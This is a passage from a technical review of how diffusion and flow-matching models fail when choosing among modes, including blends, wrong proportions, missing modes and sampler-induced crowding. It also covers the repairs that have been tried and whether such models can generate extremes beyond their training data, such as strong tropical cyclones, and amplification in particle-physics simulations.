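Sampling can then magnify the error. For the two-point data, Sarkar's analysis gives the factor by which a small displacement at the midpoint grows between σ = 1 and a lower σ:

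growth = exp(½·(1/σ² − 1 − ln(1/σ²)))

It is 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 18 at σ = 1/3. These values are calculated for the worst case, a run that stays at the midpoint. Most runs leave the midpoint early and avoid much of the growth.

### Valid choices, wrong proportions and failures to choose

The word "error" covers quite different outcomes of mode selection. Suppose a model of the two-point data generates 1,000 samples.

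| Samples | Interpretation | Valid samples |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at +1 and 500 at −1 | Legitimate random choice | All |
| 800 at +1 and 200 at −1 | Choice in the wrong proportions | All |
| 450 at +1, 450 at −1 and 100 in between | Failure to choose | 900 |

A legitimate random choice between modes needs no correction, even though any two samples may differ completely. Uncertainty is high while the choice is being made. Even with unlimited data, the exact model has a posterior variance of 1 at the midpoint. High variance at that moment therefore indicates ambiguity and does not show whether the model is about to fail.

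A single sample can't show that a model's class proportions are wrong, because each sample is valid on its own. Khilar's EDM model generated too many horses and cars and too few birds and deer, although its training data had equal numbers of each class. To check for other errors, Khilar reweighted real images to match the model's class proportions and added noise to them. The way these images split into classes closely matched the model's. The lopsidedness of the splits correlated at 0.974, compared with 0.981 between two halves of the real data. Nearly all of this model's measured error in choosing a class was therefore an error in proportions. The remaining difference was a shift of about 11% in timing, which Khilar could not explain.

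The older DDPM model did worse. Frogs made up 19% of its images instead of 10%, and even after the same reweighting, its samples split into classes at a noise level about 20% too low. Khilar suggests that the model's classes overlap more than they should.

The sampler caused part of the imbalance in EDM, since a coarse 256-step version roughly doubled it. Khilar used a classifier to steer the sampler towards the right proportions, which reduced the imbalance from about 12% to 7% as measured by an independent classifier. FID barely changed.

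Small training sets also cause wrong proportions. Twenty examples drawn from two equally common modes will split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time. A model that fits a 12-to-8 split perfectly will generate one mode 60% of the time, and only more data could correct this. Such a model has learned both modes but not their true frequencies. Mode collapse is the extreme case, in which a mode's share falls to zero or nearly zero.

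Samples that fail to commit to one mode are invalid. Cha and colleagues attribute them to averaged velocities that lead into regions of low density, but averaging alone does not explain them, because the exact velocity is also an average and still leads to −1 or +1 if the steps are small. Starting from x = 0.1 at s = 0.5, one Euler step ends at 0.20, two equal steps end at 0.95, and five end at 1.00. Samples therefore end between modes only if the steps are coarse or the learned field has an error, such as the smoothing studied in experiments on mode interpolation.

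### Buckling as a hard case

Physical systems that have several valid outcomes under one condition are a test of these definitions. For example, a slender column under a growing load stays straight up to a critical point and then bends to one side or the other. In *Bi-FORK*, Zimmel, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) trained flow-matching models on buckling beams, porous sheets that fold into patterns, and mixtures that separate into two phases. Their model generates a whole simulated history at once, so the time when the beam buckles in that history is separate from the point during generation when the sample commits to a mode.

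The beams can bend in any direction, so the valid end positions form a circle. Zimmel and colleagues call every direction a mode, which gives infinitely many. If modes must have regions of low probability between them, the whole circle is one mode, but a model can still fail to choose a direction. The average of two end positions 10° apart lies only 0.4% inside the circle and is practically valid, but the average of two opposite ones is the end position of a straight beam, which is unstable under that load. Whether blending is harmful therefore depends on which outputs the model blends rather than on the number of modes.

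The sheets fit the usual definition better, with one, two or four separate outcomes depending on their geometry and load. A sample can be invalid without looking like an average. For example, a beam that bends left at one end and right at the other is invalid, although each part looks correct. A beam that starts to buckle left and then switches to the right is also invalid.

Zimmel and colleagues assume that small disturbances have no preferred direction, so related outcomes should be equally likely. For a sheet with two outcomes, their basic model produced an 80:20 split over five sets of 16 samples. Adding a force that pushes apart samples generated at the same time changed the split to 56:44. For a sheet with four outcomes, the basic model never produced one of them, while the model with the added force produced all four, with shares between 15% and 36%. Across the test cases, though,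 the model with the force found all four outcomes only about half the time. The force can also create invalid outputs while correcting the proportions, because it can push samples away from valid solutions.

The beam results show why validity and proportions need separate measurements. GeoTDM, a competing model with rotational symmetry built in, matched the expected spread of directions better than any other model, yet 99% of its beams failed a check against the nearest valid beam. All of Bi-FORK's beams passed. The measure of proportions assigns every sample to its nearest valid outcome, even if the sample fails the check, so a beam halfway between two directions would count towards one of them.

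For the separating mixtures, even the correct proportions of the possible patterns are unknown. Many patterns can form under the same condition, and the researchers simulated only four histories per condition, plus copies with the two phases swapped. Their basic model sampled mostly from one of two mirror-image families of solutions, which is wrong because the physics treats both phases alike. But symmetry does not determine how often patterns of different shapes should occur, and four simulations are too few to estimate those frequencies.

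## Errors in choosing among modes and how they look

Errors in choosing among modes appear as blends of two modes, impossible combinations of valid parts (such as a hand with six fingers), missing modes, and modes sampled in the wrong proportions. Smoothing of the learned score explains blends well, but the evidence that it explains the other errors is weaker.

### Blends between modes

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term mode interpolation for blends in diffusion models. A model interpolates in this sense when it generates a point θ·x + (1 − θ)·y on the line between two valid samples x and y, and the true density at that point is practically zero.

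Their simplest training set contained 50,000 numbers in three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on it and generated 100 million samples. A small share fell in the gaps between neighbouring clusters, where the training set had no points. The share shrank when the researchers used more sampling steps or more training data (they tried 25,000 to 500,000 numbers). It also depended on the distance between clusters. After they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2.

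A second training set had 100,000 points in 25 clusters arranged in a square grid. Blends appeared only between nearest neighbours. When the researchers rotated the grid into a diamond, they found no blends between horizontally neighbouring clusters, which are about 1.4 times as far apart as nearest neighbours.

Aithal and colleagues could compare the learned score with the true one, which is known for these data. The true score jumps between clusters at low noise, while the network had learned a smoother transition. When they generated samples with the true score instead, the blends disappeared. Nothing else in the procedure had changed, so this is strong evidence that errors in the learned score caused the blends. Bhosale and colleagues varied the smoothness on purpose, and their experiments show more directly that it is the harmful part of the error.

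Blends can also accumulate when each new model is trained on the previous model's samples. Aithal and colleagues did this starting with the grid model's samples, and by the twentieth generation, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one.

*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that not every sample between two groups of training examples is a failure. The definition of mode interpolation therefore depends on the true density, which researchers know for synthetic clusters but not for photographs.

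### How steep the learned field must be

The two-point data, −1 and +1, show how much smoothing it takes to produce blends. In the σ notation, a deterministic sampler follows

dz/dσ = (z − m)/σ

where m is the predicted clean value. At the midpoint, the exact m has a slope of 1/σ², which is 4 at σ = 0.5 and 10,000 at σ = 0.01. Suppose that a network's slope never exceeds K. Suppose also that its prediction is 0 at the midpoint, as symmetry requires, and never leaves the range from −1 to +1.

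The size of m is then at most K times the size of z, so a run's distance from the midpoint grows no faster than 1/σ^(K−1). As σ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the distance can grow by a factor of at most 50^(K−1), which is 50 for K = 2 and 7.1 for K = 1.5.

With K = 2, every run that is within 0.01 of the midpoint at σ = 0.5 therefore ends within 0.5 of it. The density of noisy points near the midpoint is 0.108 at that noise level, so these runs make up 0.02 × 0.108, or about 0.2%, of the total. With K = 1.5, the starting interval extends 0.071 to either side of the midpoint, so the share is 1.5%.

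Both figures are lower bounds. Under the cap, runs leave the midpoint fastest if the prediction is linear, m = K·z, until it reaches −1 or +1. The table gives the shares for that best case.

| Largest slope K | Ends within 0.5 of the midpoint | Ends within 0.9 of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 0.13% |

With the exact posterior mean, practically no run would end in either range. The ramp that Chen derived for smoothed networks is flatter than any in the table for most of the run. If δ = σ, its slope is 2 at σ = 0.5 and falls towards 1 as the noise disappears. About 6% of runs then end within 0.5 of the midpoint.

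The calculation assumes infinitely small steps, so taking more sampling steps would not remove these blends, only the additional ones that coarse steps cause. Raising the cap from 1.5 to 3, which allows a steeper field, cuts the share within 0.5 of the midpoint about 300-fold. In practice a capped network would do slightly worse than in the table, because with K = 2 its slope already drops below the exact one at σ = 0.71, before the calculation begins.

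### The argument from continuity

Earlier work on GANs concluded that some blends are unavoidable, whatever the training method. A GAN's generator is a continuous function that turns Gaussian noise into an output. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) points out that a continuous function cannot map a connected space onto a disconnected one. If one noise value produces −1 and another produces +1, moving gradually from the first to the second must produce every output in between. *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) proves that some region of the noise must generate samples between modes, and proposes rejecting samples from that region.

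The argument also applies to diffusion and flow matching. Each sampling step is a continuous function of the current point and any fresh noise, so the final sample is a continuous function of all the noise drawn.

However, continuity alone does not determine how many samples are blends. Suppose a generator turns one Gaussian number into outputs near −1 and +1, and its slope never exceeds L. The noise values that produce outputs between −0.5 and +0.5 then fill an interval at least 1/L wide. If this interval lies at the centre of the noise distribution, it contains at least about 0.4/L of the probability, or 0.04% for L = 1,000. A steeper function can make this share arbitrarily small. In Aithal and colleagues' test with the true score, for example, the sampler was continuous, but they saw no blends.

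The argument also requires the noise to have fewer separate parts than the data. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) proves that the mismatch occurs when the noise is drawn from several Gaussian clusters and the data has more separate parts than there are clusters. A developer could avoid the mismatch by using more clusters, but would need to know roughly how many modes there are, which is often unclear from a small training set.

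### Impossible combinations of valid parts

Aithal and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on 5,000 simple black-and-white images. Each image had three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape appeared with probability one half. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did.

Averaging two images that have a square in different places would give two faint squares, but the model drew both squares at full strength. Aithal and colleagues therefore argue that the interpolation happens inside the network. They plotted the activations from its narrowest layer in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together. Images with two squares lay between those with a square near the top and those with a square near the bottom. This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence, because t-SNE distorts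 distances and a position in the plot does not show what caused the second square.

Aithal and colleagues found similar errors when they trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. The model generated hands with missing fingers and hands with six to eight, although the images were not blurred. They see an extra finger as the counterpart of a second square. Nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands, so they could not repeat the test that had made the blends disappear.

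One rival explanation is that networks rely too much on local information. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) studies an idealised model that has this limitation and reproduces the spatially inconsistent images that real networks generate. The theory also predicts the individual outputs of trained convolutional networks, with a median r² of about 0.94 to 0.96 on four image collections. In such a model, each finger can fit its immediate surroundings even when the number of fingers is wrong, so the error can occur without smoothing between two modes. But the theory does not yet cover networks with attention, which connects distant parts of an image, and Aithal and colleagues' hand model had attention layers.

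Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, say mode interpolation only partly explains such errors. They propose that the model adds directions of variation that the data lack, such as a changing number of fingers. Their evidence is that malformed hands had a higher local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions a sample can vary in.

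This proposal is compatible with smoothing. A bridge of invalid samples between two modes adds a direction of variation, so an inflated dimension may describe the failure without explaining how it arose. But smoothing probably does not fully explain hallucinations in images of hands, since Bhosale and colleagues found them only loosely related to score error.

### Missing modes in robot policies

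In Push-T, a standard robotics task, a robot has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. If the block starts half a turn away from the correct orientation, the robot can turn it clockwise or counterclockwise equally well. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) trained diffusion models on 206 demonstrations of this task and paired every demonstration in a training batch with its mirror image, so both directions were equally common.

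They repeated the training with ten random seeds and let each model make 50 attempts. On average, 97.6% of a model's attempts went in its more frequent direction, and eight of the ten models never used the other one. The more frequent direction varied with the seed, which suggests that the task did not favour either.

The usual performance measure did not reveal the mode loss, because the robot still covered about 95% of the target area with the block. A missing mode matters when something obstructs the preferred movement and the model has no alternative.

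The researchers traced the fault to what the networks had learned by replacing the trained networks with the exact posterior mean, calculated from the demonstrations, and keeping the same sampler and number of steps. This produced both directions about equally often. From 256 different noise samples, it reached 174 different demonstrated movements, whereas the trained networks reached 2.6 on average.

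They then measured how much the predicted movement changed when they shifted the noisy input from one group of movements towards the other. At the noise level where the two groups begin to separate, the exact prediction changed by 4.29 units, while the trained networks' prediction changed by 0.24.

The two-point calculation may explain why such a flat response leads to a missing mode instead of many blends. The same bound applies to the distance between any two runs, so when K is below 1, runs from different starting noise draw together. If the prediction is also slightly biased toward one side, nearly all runs may be on that side by the time the noise is low enough for the modes to separate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute this bias to small asymmetries from random training, which fits the variation between seeds.

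*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) derives a related limit for robot policies in general. The limit depends on the generator's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. If this constant is small, the generator cannot give a substantial share of its samples to each of many widely separated modes. Restricting the constant too strongly to stabilise a model can therefore cause mode collapse.

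Other tasks gave similar results. In two simulated tasks with four valid ways of acting, ordinary models left one of the four unused in 15 to 20 attempts per model. On a humanoid robot that could use either hand, they always used the same hand.

Ordinary training pairs movements with noise at random. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' remedy draws the same amount of noise for a batch but pairs it with movements so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Similar movements then tend to receive similar noise, and the starting noise carries information about which movement to choose. On Push-T, the share of the less common direction rose from 2.4% to 35%, with no loss of performance.

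The remedy lowered success rates on other tasks. When an object could be rotated in four valid ways, success fell from 86.7% to 73.3%, mainly because the way it restored worked only 40% of the time. On the humanoid robot, success fell from 75% to 60% in one task and from 100% to 90% in another, though these results come from only one trained model per method and task. Using the remedy from the start of training reduced coverage on Push-T to 90%, while starting it late left 77% of attempts in the preferred direction.

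### Uneven samples from deterministic samplers

A model can cover every mode and still produce some outputs far too often. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models*, found this in diffusion models whose samplers add no noise after the start. They trained models on 20,000 images, either small photographs or celebrity portraits. The individual images generated looked good, but many were unusually close to others and tended to share their background colour, facial direction or gender. Samplers that keep adding noise largely avoided the problem.

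This kind of crowding can happen within a single mode, so checking that every class is present, or even that the classes have the right proportions, would not detect it.

The researchers traced the crowding in a mixture of two clusters, where the correct velocity field is known. At high noise, the correct velocity varies smoothly, but the network's velocity had ripples. These stayed in nearly the same places as the noise decreased, so neighbouring runs converged on the same narrow paths. The density already had sharp peaks after the first fifth of the run. A sampler that adds noise keeps moving runs to new positions, where the errors differ, so they partly cancel out.

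Wider networks had larger errors at high noise, even though they fitted the field better at low noise. The same networks did not make these errors when trained only at high noise. Learning the difficult low-noise field apparently interferes with learning the easy high-noise one. Using separate networks for high and low noise reduced the crowding, as did adding a direct connection from the network's input to its output.

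This error comes from a field that varies too much at high noise, whereas blends come from a field that varies too little at low noise. Making a network steeper could therefore reduce blends but make the samples more uneven, and counting invalid samples would not detect the unevenness.

### Repairs and their costs

If smoothing causes blends, making the field steeper should remove them. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, do this during sampling, without retraining the network. They estimate the second derivative of the learned score and subtract a small multiple of it:

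sharpened score = score − α × second derivative

Between two modes, a smoothed score bends as it shifts from pointing toward one mode to pointing toward the other. Subtracting the second derivative exaggerates these bends and pushes samples away from the middle more strongly. In more than one dimension, the method uses the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in all directions. For images, Chandran and colleagues estimate it from three random directions, which takes six extra network runs at each sharpened step.

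Bhosale and colleagues instead penalize smoothness during training. Their method, Variance-Guided Score Modulation (VSM), makes the penalty large where the learned score has a small slope, especially at low noise. Calculating every slope of an image network would take too long, so the network predicts a variance for each denoising step, and they treat a small variance as a sign of a steep score.

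| Repair and data | Invalid before | Invalid after |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian sharpening, numbers in three clusters | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| Laplacian sharpening, images with a repeated shape | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| VSM, numbers in three clusters | 0.005% | 0.003% |
| VSM, 25 clusters in a plane | 1.18% | 1.08% |
| VSM, images of shapes that break any rule | 29.5% | 3.0% |
| VSM, hands | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| VSM, chess positions | 71.0% | 56.0% |

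On shapes, Laplacian sharpening cut the share of images with repeated shapes by 3.9 percentage points, but blank images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. The share of good images stayed at 92%, so the method replaced one kind of invalid image with another. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening pushes samples away from the region between modes without reliably leading them to a valid image. It worked better on the clusters, where a sample pushed out of that region has few other ways to be invalid.

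VSM reduced invalid samples on every data set in the table. The reduction was only about 9% on the grid of 25 clusters, where smoothing is the best-supported cause, and about 90% on shapes, where the cause is less certain. The error in the score fell by only 5% on the grid, which is consistent with the small reduction in invalid samples there. The large reduction on shapes does not prove that smoothing caused the invalid samples, because the penalty may also have changed training in other ways.

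The size of the gain on hands is uncertain too. In a separate comparison, Bhosale and colleagues report a fall from 11.0% to 5.0%, starting from a much lower rate than in the table. On chess, the share of valid positions that were new increased, so copying more training positions does not explain the improvement. VSM needs training from scratch or fine-tuning, and hallucinations increased again when the penalty was too strong.

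Cha and colleagues leave the field as it is and move the noisy point to a less ambiguous place. The spread of the individual velocities at a point is hard to observe directly, but it follows from the divergence of the velocity field, which adds up how fast each component of the velocity changes along its own direction. For data with d dimensions,

spread of velocities = (d + (1 − s) × divergence)/s

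The formula is exact for the ideal field and approximate for a trained network. During the first half of generation, the sampler makes one slightly shifted copy of the current point before each step, estimates the divergence at both points, and continues from the one with the lower estimate.

Sampling with the repair takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary sampling with the same number of steps. On CIFAR-10 with labels, the repair lowered FID from 3.00 to 2.32 with the Euler method, while using the extra time for more Euler steps lowered it only to 2.52. With Heun's method, a more accurate way of taking steps, the repair lowered FID from 1.90 to 1.79, while extra steps did not help (1.91).

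These results suggest that coarse steps were not the only problem. They do not show that ambiguity itself is harmful, because an exact field would generate the right distribution without avoiding ambiguous points. The repair may work by keeping samples away from places where the network's errors matter most. FID also does not measure how many images are invalid, so the size of any reduction in blends is unknown. A sampler that steers toward unambiguous points could also favour some modes over others, even if FID improves slightly.

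Sobieski and colleagues compared several other repairs, using human judges for photographs. One was Dynamic Guidance, which steers each sample towards the class that a classifier currently finds most likely. On a grid of clusters, it lowered the share of invalid samples from 20.2% to 11.1%, though it sampled the clusters less evenly. On hands, it made no difference (29.3% before and 29.7% after). This fits the view that malformed hands are more than blends between classes, but it may instead be because the classes contained no information about the number of fingers.

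Their method lowers the local intrinsic dimension near the end of sampling. It reduced malformed hands from 29.3% to 9.0% and structural errors in faces from 8.2% to 4.2%. Variety in the hands fell slightly, perhaps partly because fewer were malformed. Their theory shows that lowering the dimension also pushes samples towards peaks in the density, so the method would remove blends between modes as well as invented directions of variation. The success on hands therefore does not settle which explanation is right.

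The rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies define errors differently. For the grid of clusters, Sobieski and colleagues count a point as invalid if it is more than 3 standard deviations from the nearest cluster centre, which would reject about 1.1% of real points. Bhosale and colleagues use 6 standard deviations, which would reject almost none. For shapes, Chandran and colleagues count only repeated shapes as hallucinations, while Bhosale and colleagues also count missing and misplaced ones.

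## Generating rarer or more extreme outputs than the training data hold

The invalid samples described so far mostly lie between groups of training examples. A user may instead want valid samples beyond all of those groups, such as a storm stronger than any on record. This is extrapolation in the output itself, and it requires defining what counts as outside the data.

### What counts as outside the data

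A single number is outside the range of the training data if it is below the smallest training value or above the largest. The usual extension to more dimensions is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of training examples. By this definition, a model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it.

In high dimensions, almost every new sample falls outside the convex hull of the training data. A new number falls outside the range of 1,000 earlier ones from the same distribution with probability 2/1,001. For a small colour image with 3,072 independent random pixel values, the chance that every value stays within its range is (1 − 2/1,001)^3,072, or about 0.2%. The chance of landing inside the hull is lower still, because the hull is far smaller than the box these ranges form. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun,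 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. A new point is likely to lie inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d earlier points, which is 11 trillion for d = 100.

Real images vary in fewer ways than random pixels, but this does little to keep new images inside the hull of the training data. Even a one-dimensional curve has a high-dimensional hull if it winds through many directions. Balestriero and colleagues also passed CIFAR photographs through a trained image network and kept a random selection of its 512 output features. With 10 features, 92% of test images lay inside the hull of the 50,000 training images. With 20 features, 21% did, and with 30, none did. Networks classify test images outside the hull well, so lying outside it does not predict failure.

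An output inside the hull can still be invalid. For the two-position switch, the impossible value 0 is inside the hull of −1 and +1, and so is every blend that mode interpolation produces.

One alternative is to measure how far outside the hull a sample lies. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts this distance at about 27% of the hull's diameter for CIFAR-10 test images, and argues that these images are close enough for the training data to constrain a classifier there. Distance is more informative than whether a sample is inside or outside the hull, but it has no natural threshold and does not separate valid new images from invalid ones.

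For rare events, a more useful test is whether generated values of a quantity that matters, such as peak wind speed, ever exceed the training record. A good model must exceed it sometimes. If N training examples and one new sample are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one sets a record with probability 1/(N + 1). A perfect model trained on 1,000 examples should therefore exceed the training record about 100 times in 100,000 samples. The count depends heavily on how extreme that record happened to be, so anything from about 5 to 300 would be unremarkable. A model that never exceeds the record in that many samples has probably cut off the tail of the distribution.

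### Extremes in the interior or on the boundary

Stamatelopoulos and Sapsis (2025), in *Can diffusion models capture extreme event statistics?*, propose predicting from the training set whether a model will extend the tail. They conjecture that the model can extend it if the known extremes lie in the interior of the data, but not if they lie near the boundary.

Their algorithm estimates how close a training example is to the edge of the data. It collects the example's neighbours within a set distance and finds the one in the densest surroundings. The direction towards that neighbour should point into the data. The algorithm then splits the neighbourhood with a plane through the example, perpendicular to this direction, and divides the number of points on the inner side by the number on the outer side. The ratio is near 1 deep inside the data and large at the edge.

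They compared diffusion models on three data sets. In each, they studied a difference between nearby values in the same example, such as the change in a particle's velocity over a short time.

| Data | Training examples | Where the extremes lie | Generated tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a 2,000-dimensional ball, with radii from a Weibull distribution | 15,000 | Near the boundary | Missing beyond ±0.2 |
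| Waves from a simplified model of wave turbulence, 8,192 values each | 3,700 | Mostly in the interior | Right shape out to ±1.5, but wrong absolute probabilities |
| Particle velocities in a turbulent flow, 2,000 values each | About 98,000 | At least 46% to 70% in the interior, depending on the time lag | Close to the reference |

In the wave data, an extreme can lie in the interior. Ten waves of height 1 add up to a wave of height 10 if their crests coincide, even though the timing of each is ordinary. A model that has learned how waves combine could produce such a wave even if the training data contain no example of one. A point far from the centre of the ball has no such ordinary components.

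The evidence for the criterion is thin because only one data set, the ball, has its extremes on the boundary, and it also differs from the others in dimension. The ball fills 2,000 dimensions, whereas Stamatelopoulos and Sapsis estimate that the wave data have a dimension of just under 4. The model may have failed on the ball because 15,000 points are far too few for 2,000 dimensions. Stamatelopoulos and Sapsis also use a generous cutoff for the interior, one standard deviation above the mean ratio. At least half the points in any data set fall below such a cutoff, so a share of 46% does not show that extremes avoid the boundary.

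### Why a bounded slope gives thin tails

A limit on how steep the learned field can be leads to blends between modes, and a similar limit restricts extremes. Suppose a generator turns a Gaussian number z into an output G(z) that increases with z, and its slope never exceeds L. For positive z, G(z) is then at most G(0) + L·z, so

P(output > G(0) + t) ≤ P(z > t/L)

The right-hand side shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/(2L²)). A heavy tail shrinks far more slowly, for example like 1/t³, so for any L it exceeds the bound once t is large enough. The same bound holds for a generator with many noise values and any single quantity computed from its output. L then limits how fast that quantity changes with the noise, and the quantity's median replaces G(0). The bound also applies to diffusion and flow-matching samplers if every step has a limited slope, because a finite number of such steps has a limited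 slope overall.

For example, take data that exceed t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A training set of 1,000 values contains on average one above 10. Suppose a model learns the correct map up to that point, where its slope is 11.2, and continues in a straight line beyond it. The last column assumes instead that the model learned from the logarithms of the data and continues in a straight line on that scale.

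| Frequency of the event | True size | Model of the raw data | Model of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 29 | 65 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 43 | 261 |

The model of the raw data would produce a value above 100 less than once in 10²⁸ samples, when the true rate is once in a million. A steeper network could match the true tail over any practical range, but the training data do not determine how steep it should be in the tail. Taking logarithms of the data helps, and so would starting from noise with a heavier tail, but both rely on knowledge about the tail that a small training set cannot provide.

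The ball's radii follow a Weibull distribution whose tail shrinks like exp(−r^1.5). This tail is also heavier than a Gaussian one, so a bounded slope may have contributed to the failure on the ball.

### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested extrapolation directly by removing the extremes from a training set. Gray swans are physically possible events that are absent from the record. The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, and data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

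They deleted every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms. As a control, they deleted the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, with pressures below 970 hPa.

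The control version did about as well as one trained on all the data. The version trained without strong cyclones matched them on global weather and storm tracks, but its forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in its training set, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

The spread of the forecasts did not reveal this failure. For each storm, Sun and colleagues ran the five trained networks from 51 slightly different starting conditions, and none of the forecasts reached the lowest pressure observed. The few that got down to 970 hPa came from runs that had become numerically unstable.

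The training set still contained strong storms outside the tropics, so it included pressures below 988 hPa. These storms did not help the model, probably because they form differently from tropical cyclones. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones.

Removing strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic hurt the forecasts much less. The models still predicted that unseen storms in that region would intensify, and for 3 of 13 Pacific storms the forecasts were about as good as with all the data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same kind of transfer between regions for Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024.

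These results also show that the range of one quantity is a weak definition of extrapolation. The training data represented a pressure of 970 hPa well for one kind of storm and poorly for another. Similar events elsewhere in the training data helped the model more than similar values did.

FourCastNet is deterministic, so it returns one forecast for each starting state instead of sampling from a distribution. Such models tend to predict an average of the possible outcomes, which weakens peaks. Averaging does not explain the failure here, since the control version had the same design. Sun and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other weather models that learn in similar ways, but they did not repeat the test with a generative model.

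### Cyclone forecasts from generative models

Two evaluations published in 2026 tested generative models on strong cyclones when the training data included such storms. One, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), compared several models on 178 cyclones. For 2025, it tested GenCast, a diffusion model, and FGN, which generates varied forecasts by randomly perturbing its networks, against the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. Of the 41 storms that could be scored, FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than the ensemble did for about 90%, and GenCast did so for 78%.

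FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak cyclone winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The models may have learned this bias from their training data, ERA5, which also underestimates these winds. Their winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on data with stronger storms. An inability to extrapolate is also possible, but it is a less simple explanation. The models did reproduce the link between wind and pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference data.

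Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, provide evidence that better training data can largely correct underestimated winds. Their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, uses the FGN method but is also trained on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, including their maximum winds. Its intensity forecasts were more accurate than those of HAFS, a specialised high-resolution model from the US weather agency, even though its grid was as coarse as GenCast's. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its five-day track forecasts were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the ECMWF ensemble.

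WeatherNext Cyclones can also produce 1,000 forecasts at a time instead of the usual 50. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 39% chance of appearing among 50 forecasts and is almost certain to appear among 1,000. This makes rare outcomes easier to find only if the model gives them roughly the right probability. Neither evaluation removed strong storms from the training data, so it is still unknown whether a generative model would pass Sun and colleagues' test.

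Researchers can also search for an unprecedented storm instead of waiting for one to appear. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic. They used gradient descent to find small changes in the starting conditions that would turn the storm towards the US coast in a weather model, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The resulting storm had a minimum pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. This shows that ordinary conditions can lie close to extreme ones in such a model. But an optimiser can exploit the model's errors, so a storm found this way needs a separate physical check.

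### Finer detail than the training data

Particle physicists have a different use for extrapolation. Simulating collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) takes a lot of computation, so they would like to simulate a few, train a generative model on them, and generate the rest. This is only useful if the generated samples describe the true distribution better than the training set does.

Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, showed in simple examples that such a gain is possible, and measured it with an amplification factor:

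G = n_equiv / n_train

Here n_equiv is the number of real samples that would describe the true distribution as accurately as an unlimited number of generated ones. A model amplifies its training data if G is above 1.

*Forecasting Generative Amplification* (Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 training numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution of width 1. The true share of the distribution between 0 and 0.5 is 19.1%. Estimating that share by counting the training numbers in the interval gives a typical error of 1.2 percentage points. Fitting a Gaussian of width 1 to the training numbers and sampling from it without limit gives a typical error of 0.15 points. Counting would need about 70,000 training numbers to be as accurate, so G is about 70.

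The gain comes from assuming the right shape. If the true width were 1.1, the fitted model would overestimate the share by 1.6 points however many samples it generated, and G would drop to about 0.55, making the training data the better source.

Neural networks rely on a weaker assumption, roughly that the distribution is smooth, and gain less. Bahl and colleagues trained them on points scattered around a ring and divided the points by radius into 20 groups of equal size. In one inner group, G was 2.6 in two dimensions and 1.9 in four. In the outermost group, G was below 1 in two dimensions and close to 0 in four, so the model represented the tail less accurately than its training data did.

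Amplification is possible even where training data are rare. Bahl and colleagues also trained networks on about 500,000 simulated collisions that produced pairs of top quarks. Only about 400 of these fell in a range of high mass, yet the best network reached a G of about 2 there, a result confirmed with a large set of unused simulations. Over all collisions, the same kind of test gave a G of only about 0.1, because the test was sensitive to any difference between generated and real data. An amplification factor therefore applies to a particular region and measure.

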